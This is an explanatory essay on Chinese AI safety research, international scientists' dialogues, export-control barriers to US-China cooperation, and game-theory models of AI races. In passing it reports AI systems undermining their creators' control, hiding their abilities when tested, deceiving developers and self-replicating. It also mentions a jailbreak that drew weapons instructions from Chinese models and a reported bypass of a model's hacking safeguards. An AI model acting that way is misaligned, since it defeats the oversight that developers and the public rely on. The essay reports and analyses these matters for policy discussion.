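Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, keeps the fullest record of Chinese safety research. The 2024 edition of its survey, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months and named 11 groups that had written a substantial portion of them. Concordia released the 2026 edition in July, with a companion website. By then, Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 papers a month, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, The Cognitive Revolution's account of a visit by the podcast host Nathan Labenz. Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about one in ten of the papers in the database.

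Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. At the low end, the West would publish about as many as China, and at the high end, several times more. The comparison is unreliable because he did not apply Concordia's rules for what counts as a safety paper. The number of papers is also a poor guide to their value, since a paper that introduces a new line of research counts the same as one that repeats it on a Chinese model.

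Labenz found that many of the Chinese papers closely resembled Western ones. Speakers at talks he attended credited METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute as inspiration. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers would bring something the West lacks. Repeating an experiment is still useful because it shows whether a result holds for other models. The Peking University work on how alignment wears off also went beyond repetition.

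A ChinaTalk writer who has lived in Beijing thinks lack of money is the main obstacle to more alignment research in China. In San Francisco or London, a graduate who worries about AI can build a well-paid career in AI safety, while in China the work is closer to a hobby outside doctoral programmes and a handful of positions. The writer estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and that independent Chinese groups get almost nothing. China has 539 billionaires, but its charity law puts charities' work under Communist Party leadership, and donors prefer safe causes such as education and health.

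Western donors can't easily fill the gap. Since 2016, foreign non-profits have needed either a registered office in China or an approved Chinese partner, and public-security authorities oversee the system. This leaves safety research mostly to state-backed institutes that also have other tasks. These institutes can do good work, but they are less likely to employ a young researcher for years on an idea that no official yet takes seriously, which is how much early Western work on alignment began.

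### Four ways of taking part

"Including" Chinese researchers can mean several things, and they make very different demands on governments.

Some Chinese researchers join Western laboratories. Among Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 researchers, more than half of those employed by companies work for one of seven large American technology firms. Simon (2026) argues that Washington worries too much about training China's talent and too little about what it would lose by turning that talent away. An engineer from Wuhan who works on safety at Google makes Google's models safer, but the models that Alibaba and Z.ai release benefit only if Google publishes the results. Researchers also need visas to take this route.

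Other Chinese researchers write papers with Western colleagues. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a review of the field led by Peking University, had co-authors at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. In May 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan joined Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science* that advises governments. Joint work becomes sensitive when researchers need access to a company's best models, but neither of these papers required it.

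The largest group publishes in parallel, and anyone may read and reuse the results, so the Peking University team could improve a Stanford model without asking Stanford. But Americans follow Chinese work less closely than Chinese readers follow American work. Labenz describes a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to report daily on American safety debates, while no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at a leading Chinese university.

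Beijing can also restrict what Chinese researchers publish. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said all of them were already public. According to Colville, it later took the list down and said that future findings would appear in state databases.

Finally, scientists can meet and agree on which dangers and research problems to prioritize. These meetings are the most visible form of cooperation between China and the West on AI safety, and they have produced two main series of statements.

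### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together at least four times. Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, signed each of the first three IDAIS statements, and Hinton signed from the second on, according to the participants' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) records that Yao and Zhang attended the conference where Altman spoke. Both signed the first IDAIS statement less than five months later.

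Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley also signed the statement from that first meeting, held near Oxford in October 2023. The signatories asked governments to require developers to register models above a certain level of capability, and to define red lines that would trigger an immediate shutdown. They wanted AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists said what the red lines should be. Besides the ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, they named four things that no AI system should do:

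- take steps to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help someone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious harm
- consistently mislead its own developers about its abilities or its likelihood of crossing the other lines.

The Venice meeting in September 2024 dealt with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called on states to encourage safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and fund independent research on verification. Developers would have to demonstrate to their own national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. An international body would coordinate those authorities and could later set standards for checking their work. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests that states might punish violations by closing their markets to noncompliant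 models. No foreign inspector would need to enter a Chinese or American laboratory at first, which makes the plan easier to accept than the agency OpenAI proposed in 2023.

By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the participants considered misalignment a present danger. They wrote that some existing systems already showed the ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for safety assurances from developers before release, red lines that others could verify, and investment in systems that are safe by design.

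The signatories agreed in writing on fairly specific limits despite their political differences. But they chose to attend, and most had long been worried about extreme risks, so their agreement does not show what Chinese or American scientists think in general.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government brought together a broader group of researchers in April 2025. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists research problems in three areas: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. It contains no demands on states, so researchers from rival companies could contribute without taking a position on regulation.

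A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of its 14 steering committee members work at Chinese organisations, among them Yao, Zhang, Xue, and Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory. The contributors include employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

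DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai do not appear on the list of names, and neither does xAI. Employees of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes and of the EU's AI Office took part, but nobody from CAISI, the American institute, did.

The update adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because the contributors concluded from recent incidents that prevention alone was not enough. It emphasizes misuse, the safety of open-weight models, and AI that resists oversight. To address resistance to oversight, the contributors want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and hides what it can do. They also want ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

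Casper and Mindermann argue that a competitor loses little or nothing by sharing such research. That is plausible for a better test of deception but less so for work on controlling agents, since a company that can rely on its agents can sell them more widely. According to the update itself, doubts about reliability hold back adoption.

### Whether the statements changed policy

The clearest traces are in China, mostly in institutions and vocabulary. In February 2025, five months after the Venice statement asked for safety institutes, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which calls itself the counterpart of the British and American institutes. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Xue also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built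 Their Own AI Safety Institute*, find it credible that CnAISDA has government support.

The scientists gained an official platform, but it is hard to credit the Venice statement with that. Britain and the United States had set up their own institutes from late 2023, and China had reason to want a body that could represent it in talks with them. CnAISDA does less than its counterparts. Its main job in 2025 was to represent China abroad, and it did not appear to be set up to test models independently. It is a network of people who already work at Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and other institutions. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA faced obstacles to turning its ambition into influence.

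The red lines have influenced official language. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework, from a national standards committee, lists models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. Much of this matches what the scientists wrote in Beijing. But the framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capability, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in The Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

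The phrase "global public good" has also been used in different senses. The Venice scientists used it for AI safety, which they wanted states to pay for jointly. Xi Jinping used it when talking about sharing the benefits of AI. In 2025 he told a Politburo study session that AI itself could be such a good, and he stressed helping poorer countries build up their own AI, as Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China reported.

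There are even fewer examples in the West. OpenAI's short-lived promise of a fifth of its computing power for alignment was well short of the third of research budgets that the Oxford signatories asked for. The red line against self-improvement has not deterred developers in either country. They can say that people still approve each step, which its wording allows.

### Content control and loss of control

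Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and officials use it when discussing politically sensitive text as well as AI that escapes human control. Sceptics say the political meaning comes first, and that Western scientists who welcome Chinese interest in "AI safety" may therefore be misunderstanding what Beijing means.

Good evidence suggests that the Chinese government puts political security and present harms ahead of frontier risks. In a September 2026 article, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed threats to political security first among six main risks of AI, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026). The others include attacks on infrastructure, foreign spying and limits on technology exports, but not AI that turns against its developers. AI Safety in China noted that the country's first national standards on AI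 security, completed in 2025, also dealt with present harms and left frontier risks aside. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July study which found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

Strict regulation has not made Chinese models hard to misuse. In late 2025, testers at the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, used a simple, years-old trick to get instructions for making weapons and drugs from models by DeepSeek and Alibaba. The group's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that this took about five minutes, while OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after one attempt. The Chinese government's rules keep chatbots away from forbidden political topics, but it had evidently not made sure that they would refuse to explain how to produce anthrax. The test was informal,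 and it concerned misuse, which is a different problem from loss of control.

Chinese safety research goes beyond censorship. Concordia's count covers frontier safety, and its newsletters describe Chinese papers on deception and on making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Its newsletter AI Safety in China also describes work on how easily agents replicate themselves. Concordia tests models itself, including for loss of control, which researchers who cared only about censorship would have little reason to measure. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

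Chinese officials have also become more concerned about extreme AI risks, though more slowly. Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that evidence was mounting that Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western fears of such risks, which had been unclear for most of the previous five years. The following year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. In September 2026 *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes such risks seriously and rejects only the suggestion that its own progress is the danger.

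The sceptics are therefore right about China's binding rules and mostly wrong about its alignment researchers. The scientists who attend the international dialogues are harder to judge, because they work within limits that the party sets. In January 2026 Zeng Yi told the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, that current safety methods would probably fail for superintelligent AI and that countries should slow the race towards it. He recommended Xi's governance initiative for this. Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, reads this as a sign that such scientists serve Beijing's plan for a China-centred system of AI governance. Endorsing Xi's initiative may also be the only way to get a warning about superintelligence into that newspaper.

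The two kinds of safety share some techniques. A method like the one in *Safe RLHF* can keep a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb or from discussing Tiananmen Square, depending on what the raters mark as harmful. Censorship has also become useful for research on deception. Researchers had been training models to lie in order to study models that hide what they know. In January 2026, a team from Berkeley and Google DeepMind instead used Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and tested methods of extracting what the models knew about censored political subjects.

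## What can be shared with a rival, and what the law forbids

Some alignment methods make AI more useful as well as safer. The best-known example is the training method behind ChatGPT. When alignment work produces such methods, inviting Chinese researchers to join it, as Altman did in 2023, also helps a competitor.

### The safety method that improved the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which came closer to a backflip. A separate model learned to predict their answers, and the robot practised until it scored well with that model. Learning the backflip took about 900 comparisons.

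OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. GPT-3 had acquired nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, but it tended to continue a text instead of answering the question in it. Training with human feedback made the model do what users asked. This is alignment in the plainest sense, and it also helped turn a research tool into a product when ChatGPT came out that November.

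*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "capability externality" for cases where safety work improves performance as a side effect. It cites *Safe RLHF*, a paper from Peking University. Researchers in both countries have already shared their work on this method, since Americans published the idea and a Chinese team refined it and published the result.

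A rival that reads such a paper still lacks the human ratings, the model trained on them and the engineers who have made the method work at scale. Companies guard those much more closely than the idea. Many other safety methods would help a rival less. A test that detects when a model is lying reveals a fault, but the developer still has to find a way to fix it.

### Which kinds of safety work carry the least risk

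Bucknall and colleagues name four risks for a government that works with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance AI abilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It could help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, studying how AI might attack a country's networks requires knowing how those networks are defended. Finally, the rival could use the project for sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

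They then rate four areas of work against these risks. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared software and computers, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
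|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the easier areas for cooperation, but they don't advise against cooperating on the other two. Protocols are easier because they mostly record what both sides already know. Their weakness is political, because states and companies can use standards to favour themselves. The paper cites China, which has held foreign companies operating there to telecoms standards that suit Chinese firms, but it treats such misuse as an exception.

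The ratings are the judgement of 22 authors, all at Western institutions. A Chinese team might worry more about sabotage, particularly if the shared equipment were American. The paper also doesn't cover the benefits of cooperation, so a low risk rating doesn't mean a project is worth doing.

More seriously for anyone interested in Altman's proposal, none of the four areas is alignment itself. The paper does not rate new ways of training a model to be honest, or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Judging those requires looking at exactly what would be shared.

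### From a test protocol to the weights

An evaluation protocol is about the safest thing to share. It might specify how many attempts a model gets at each task, which tools it may use and how testers report failures. The techniques testers use to get a model's best performance are more sensitive, because they can also improve products. Researchers found that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into products. A protocol can require testers to try hard to get a model's best performance without listing every technique.

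It is harder to judge whether interpretability methods are safe to share. A technique for finding the part of a model that is active when it lies would work on Chinese and American models alike, and both countries would be safer if both used it. But it might also help engineers build better models. In 2022, a Stanford group designed H3, an alternative to the standard language-model architecture, partly by using a test from interpretability research on how models repeat patterns. So far, such benefits have been small compared with the gains from more computing power and data. Publishing a method also gives away much less than publishing what a company learned by using it on its best model, since those findings could show how the model works.

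Sharing a dangerous-capability test set is risky because of what it contains. A good test of whether AI can help make a biological weapon includes expert questions and their correct answers. A hostile government could learn from the answers, or use the questions to measure its progress towards a model that can do such work well. The set also stops being useful if it leaks, because developers can train on it. Two governments could instead agree on the design of a test, write their own questions separately, and exchange only scores. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure computing environments in which one party tests another's model without revealing the questions.

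A rival that obtains a model's weights gets the whole model without paying to train it, and no one proposes that OpenAI send its weights to Beijing for the sake of safety. Rivals could still agree on standards for protecting weights, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, just as countries share encryption standards but keep their own keys. Cooperation would be somewhat awkward for the United States and China, since each country's companies fear theft by the other country most, but both would gain if criminals found it harder to steal a frontier model.

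### The precedent of the nuclear locks

The United States has given a safety device to an enemy before. In the early 1960s it had just developed permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because a Soviet officer acting alone could have started a war that killed Americans.

The Americans shared basic designs. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both sides saw the benefit of preventing an accident, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Some of the explaining was done in public, as when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a speech on arms control in December 1962.

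Later locks were harder to share because engineers built them deep into the weapon. After 2001, American officials debated whether to offer them to Pakistan. The New York Times reported in 2007 that they withheld the locks and gave other security equipment instead. One fear was that the locks would reveal too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable their bombs, which is the sabotage risk in Bucknall's list.

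A test protocol resembles the early locks, since one can explain it without describing the model. Alignment training is more like the later ones. It changes the model itself, and a company can't fully explain how it made its best model safe without explaining a good deal about how it made the model. The comparison also fails in one respect that favours caution. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, while human feedback made language models more useful. (Even the locks had a side effect, because they made Washington more comfortable about keeping nuclear weapons on allied territory in Europe.)

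### A joint project under American law

Suppose a group at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and another at a Californian university want to study whether models hide their abilities when they notice they are being tested. Both groups want to publish the results.

Since 25 March 2025, the academy has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods and technology without a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). The bureau, which runs the department's export controls, stated that the academy had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The notice gives no evidence for these claims. The academy now needs a licence for every item that the export rules cover,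 and officials refuse by default.

The academy protested that its research is open to the public and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). It also called itself a "private non-profit" institution, though it is state-backed (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). Neither its state backing nor its safety work settles whether it also worked for the military. Zhipu (Z.ai) had joined the list that January (Federal Register, 2025).

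The two groups may still talk. American export rules do not cover published information, so the Californians can send papers to Beijing, discuss them by video and use any code that is already public. The rules also do not cover the results of fundamental research, meaning work that scientists intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret. A joint paper is therefore legal in principle, even with a listed partner.

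The exemption covers the results of the research but not everything used to produce them. If an American company lent the Californians confidential software for the project, the exemption would not cover passing it on. They could often share it with an ordinary Chinese university anyway, because most general-purpose software needs no licence for China, but they would need a licence to share even that kind of software with the academy. The Californians would also lose the exemption if a sponsor could forbid them to publish.

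If researchers in California show controlled technology to a visiting Chinese citizen, US law treats this as a deemed export to China, even though the technology has not left the country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, so the same researchers could show the technology to a Chinese colleague with a green card.

A Chinese researcher who wants to work in the United States also needs a visa. Under a 2020 proclamation by Trump, the United States refuses student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support the Chinese military's use of civilian technology. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, and such shifts make it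 hard for a young scientist choosing between California and Shanghai to plan.

Institutions often restrict contact more than the law requires, because a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. In May 2019, after the United States listed Huawei, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that reviewing was allowed. A university lawyer who has never dealt with a listed AI laboratory may well advise a professor to choose another partner.

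Cooperation was common at least until recently. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. These figures leave out 2023 and 2024, for which the counts were incomplete, so they don't measure the effect of the academy's listing.

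### The same project under Chinese law

The Beijing group must follow China's data laws, which since 2021 have required a government security assessment before anyone sends "important data" abroad and have restricted the export of personal information. In March 2024 the internet regulator relaxed these rules for academic cooperation, provided that the data contain no important data or personal information. The logs of a model taking a test should qualify. A large set of conversations with Chinese users probably would not, though researchers need such conversations to study how people misuse chatbots.

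If the government paid for the research, a 2018 regulation also applies. Authors who want to give their data to a foreign journal must first give them to their own institution, and they may not share data that officials judge to touch on national security.

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that need a licence for export. In 2020 the government added systems that recommend content to users and certain AI interfaces for speech and text, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. The catalogue does not name alignment methods, but officials can interpret it broadly. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, complied with the export rules. Like the deemed export rule, China's Export Control Law treats giving a controlled item to a foreigner as an export wherever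 it happens.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway were to report their plans before leaving and, once back, what they had done on the trip. Other press reports that month described DeepSeek employees who had to hand in their passports. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Chinese scientists have continued to attend meetings abroad. The accounts suggest that the authorities watch company staff more closely than professors, which matters because company staff know the strongest models best.

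### Company bans and the dispute over distillation

Our two groups would also need models to test. They can download Alibaba's Qwen or OpenAI's gpt-oss without permission. The strongest American models are available only through their developers, who do not serve China. OpenAI had never listed China as a supported country, and in 2024 it began to block Chinese developers. Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it barred any company more than half owned by organisations in China or another unsupported country, wherever the company operates.

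Anthropic said that Chinese law can require the companies it covers to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever their managers prefer. These companies could also use Anthropic's models to serve the Chinese military or improve their own AI through distillation.

In February 2026 Anthropic published details of what it considered industrial-scale distillation. It claimed that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is good training material. In others, it asked for harmless versions of politically sensitive questions, presumably so that its own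 model could learn to avoid the sensitive ones.

Anthropic based its accusation on internet addresses, account data and similar traces, which outsiders can't check. Its numbers also don't show how much the copying helped. It attributed less than 1% of the exchanges to DeepSeek, the company that American politicians mention most. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress earlier that month. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese companies of running such campaigns against American developers generally. China's Foreign Ministry rejected the charge as groundless.

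DeepSeek had given a more specific answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model. The company denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models, and might have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. The denial covers R1 but not the later traffic that Anthropic described.

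Distillation is an ordinary technique that American developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. Chinese labs that use it on Claude through false accounts break the provider's terms, but it is much less clear that they infringe copyright, because American courts have refused to recognise an AI system as an author. Suing would also be awkward for American developers, who are themselves defending lawsuits for training on other people's writing. The safety objection remains, because a lab that copies Claude's ability to find software flaws doesn't automatically copy the safeguards that stop Claude from helping criminals.

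Protection against distillation makes work harder for safety researchers everywhere. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one reason. The full text would help competitors, but it would also help outside researchers in London or Beijing who want to know whether a model is planning to deceive.

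### Eighteen days in June 2026

Until June 2026, most bans on using American models came from the companies themselves. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order included the company's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

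The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. From what it had seen, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and had found only a few minor, known weaknesses. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to trick, so the industry could release almost nothing under this standard. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

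Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress with the government on the risks, and allowed it to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). A Commerce spokesman said the action protected both national security and American leadership in AI. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes his letter, which ended the licence requirement for exports of the models, including deemed exports. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had by then added safeguards against misuse for hacking and agreed to work more closely with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

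The order treated a British engineer at Anthropic the same as a Chinese army officer, so it was not aimed at China in particular. But it matters for joint research because the government applied export law to the use of a model that never leaves the company's servers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation and advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. American AI companies employ many foreign scientists, as the talent figures suggest, so a lasting order of this kind would prevent some of the people responsible for making a model safe from using it.

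### The case for the restrictions, and what they cost

The best argument for the restrictions holds even if Chinese scientists are trustworthy. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so a researcher in Beijing may sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe and still be unable to promise that what she learns will stay in her laboratory. Nobody can take back a method or a set of weights once a rival has it. And because the restrictions don't cover published research, their defenders can say that most alignment work remains open to Chinese readers.

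That last point is true of papers but much less true of models. Chinese teams have done much of their best-known safety work, including the Fudan experiments on self-replication, on open-weight models. They would have done some of this anyway, because open models are cheap and convenient. But if dangerous behaviour appears first in the strongest closed models, researchers who can't use those models will study it months late.

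The same barrier weakens any future agreement. CAISI can download a Chinese model and test it within days of its release, but no Chinese institute can do the same with Claude or GPT, so Beijing has to take American claims about their safety largely on trust. American companies have good reasons not to hand their models to a Chinese government body, but they could let such a body submit tests for a neutral party to run, or let it watch American evaluators run a shared set of tests.

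The US government has already made one exception of this kind. In 2022 the Commerce Department found that American firms were avoiding international standards meetings because they feared breaking the law if a listed Chinese company attended. It changed the rules to let firms share certain less sensitive technology with listed organisations for work on standards. A similar exception for agreed safety topics, beginning with test protocols and incident definitions, would reveal very little, according to Bucknall's ratings. It would also mean that the Californian group would not need to consult its university's lawyers.

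## Why rival states race, and when they would hold back

American export law limits joint work with Chinese laboratories because Washington wants to stay ahead in AI. Beijing, for its part, does not want to stay behind. Both governments might prefer that everyone move at a slower, safer pace and still race, because neither can control the other's pace. Whether they are in this position depends largely on how bad each thinks an AI disaster would be compared with losing the race.

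### A worked example

Suppose two states are building very powerful AI. Each decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hold back or to race. Holding back means working slowly and carefully, so even if both hold back, one still gets there first. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real values.

Winning the race is worth 10 to a state and losing is worth 4, since the loser can still use some of the winner's technology. The risk of disaster is 5% if both states hold back, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. A disaster is worth D to each state, whichever one caused it. If there is no disaster, a lone racer wins 80% of the time, and if both race or both hold back, each is equally likely to win.

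A state that races against one that holds back has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. If it does, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4, or 8.8. Its overall expected payoff is therefore 0.8 × 8.8 + 0.2 × D, or 7.04 if D is 0. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| Own choice / other's choice | D = 0 | D = −5 | D = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold / hold | 6.65 | 6.40 | 6.15 |
| race / hold | 7.04 | 6.04 | 5.04 |
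| hold / race | 4.16 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| race / race | 4.90 | 3.40 | 1.90 |

At D = 0, a disaster wipes out the gains but does no further harm. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 7.04 instead of 6.65 if the other holds back, and 4.90 instead of 4.16 if the other races. So both race and get 4.90, though each would have had 6.65 if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

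At D = −5, a state does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back (6.40 against 6.04), but still does better by racing if it expects the other to race (3.40 against 3.16). This is usually called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

At D = −10, holding back is best whatever the other state does. Joining a race would raise the risk of disaster from 20% to 30%, which outweighs the better odds of winning.

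With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma ends once D falls below −2.6, and a state no longer needs to trust its rival once D falls below −7.4.

### Beliefs, trust and verification

Each government acts on its own estimate of D, and one government that doubts the danger is enough to start a race. If Washington puts D at −5 but thinks Beijing puts it at 0, it will expect Beijing to race and will race too. Evidence of danger therefore helps most when both governments accept it and each knows the other does.

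A government's choice also depends on how bad it thinks losing would be. If it values losing at 0 instead of 4, it would hold back when its rival does only if D were below −11. Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world has this effect on anyone who believes it. Promises to share AI's benefits have the opposite effect. If losing were worth 7, holding back would be the best choice even at D = 0.

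How much a state must trust its rival also depends on D. At D = −3, a state should hold back only if it is at least 88% sure that its rival will too, while at D = −5 it needs to be only 40% sure.

Verification can supply some of that trust, and in the prisoner's dilemma it can also deter cheating. Suppose that both states have agreed to hold back at D = 0, and that a state which catches the other racing in time will race on equal terms. The cheat then gets 4.90 instead of 7.04, so cheating doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught is above about 18%. That sounds easy, but "in time" is a demanding condition, since an inspector who finds the secret project a week before it succeeds is of no use. (Some strategists would rather deter a racer by threatening to sabotage its data centres.)

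### Racing to the precipice, and later models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e. The enmity e ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

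If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the risk of disaster for n teams with enmity e is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces their risk to zero.

The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everybody's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut back on safety. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become, and this result weighs against that advice. But Armstrong and colleagues modelled teams with no agreement to keep. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared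 Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, summarises a paper by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Sharing such information therefore looks riskier between states that are racing without an agreement than between states trying to keep one.

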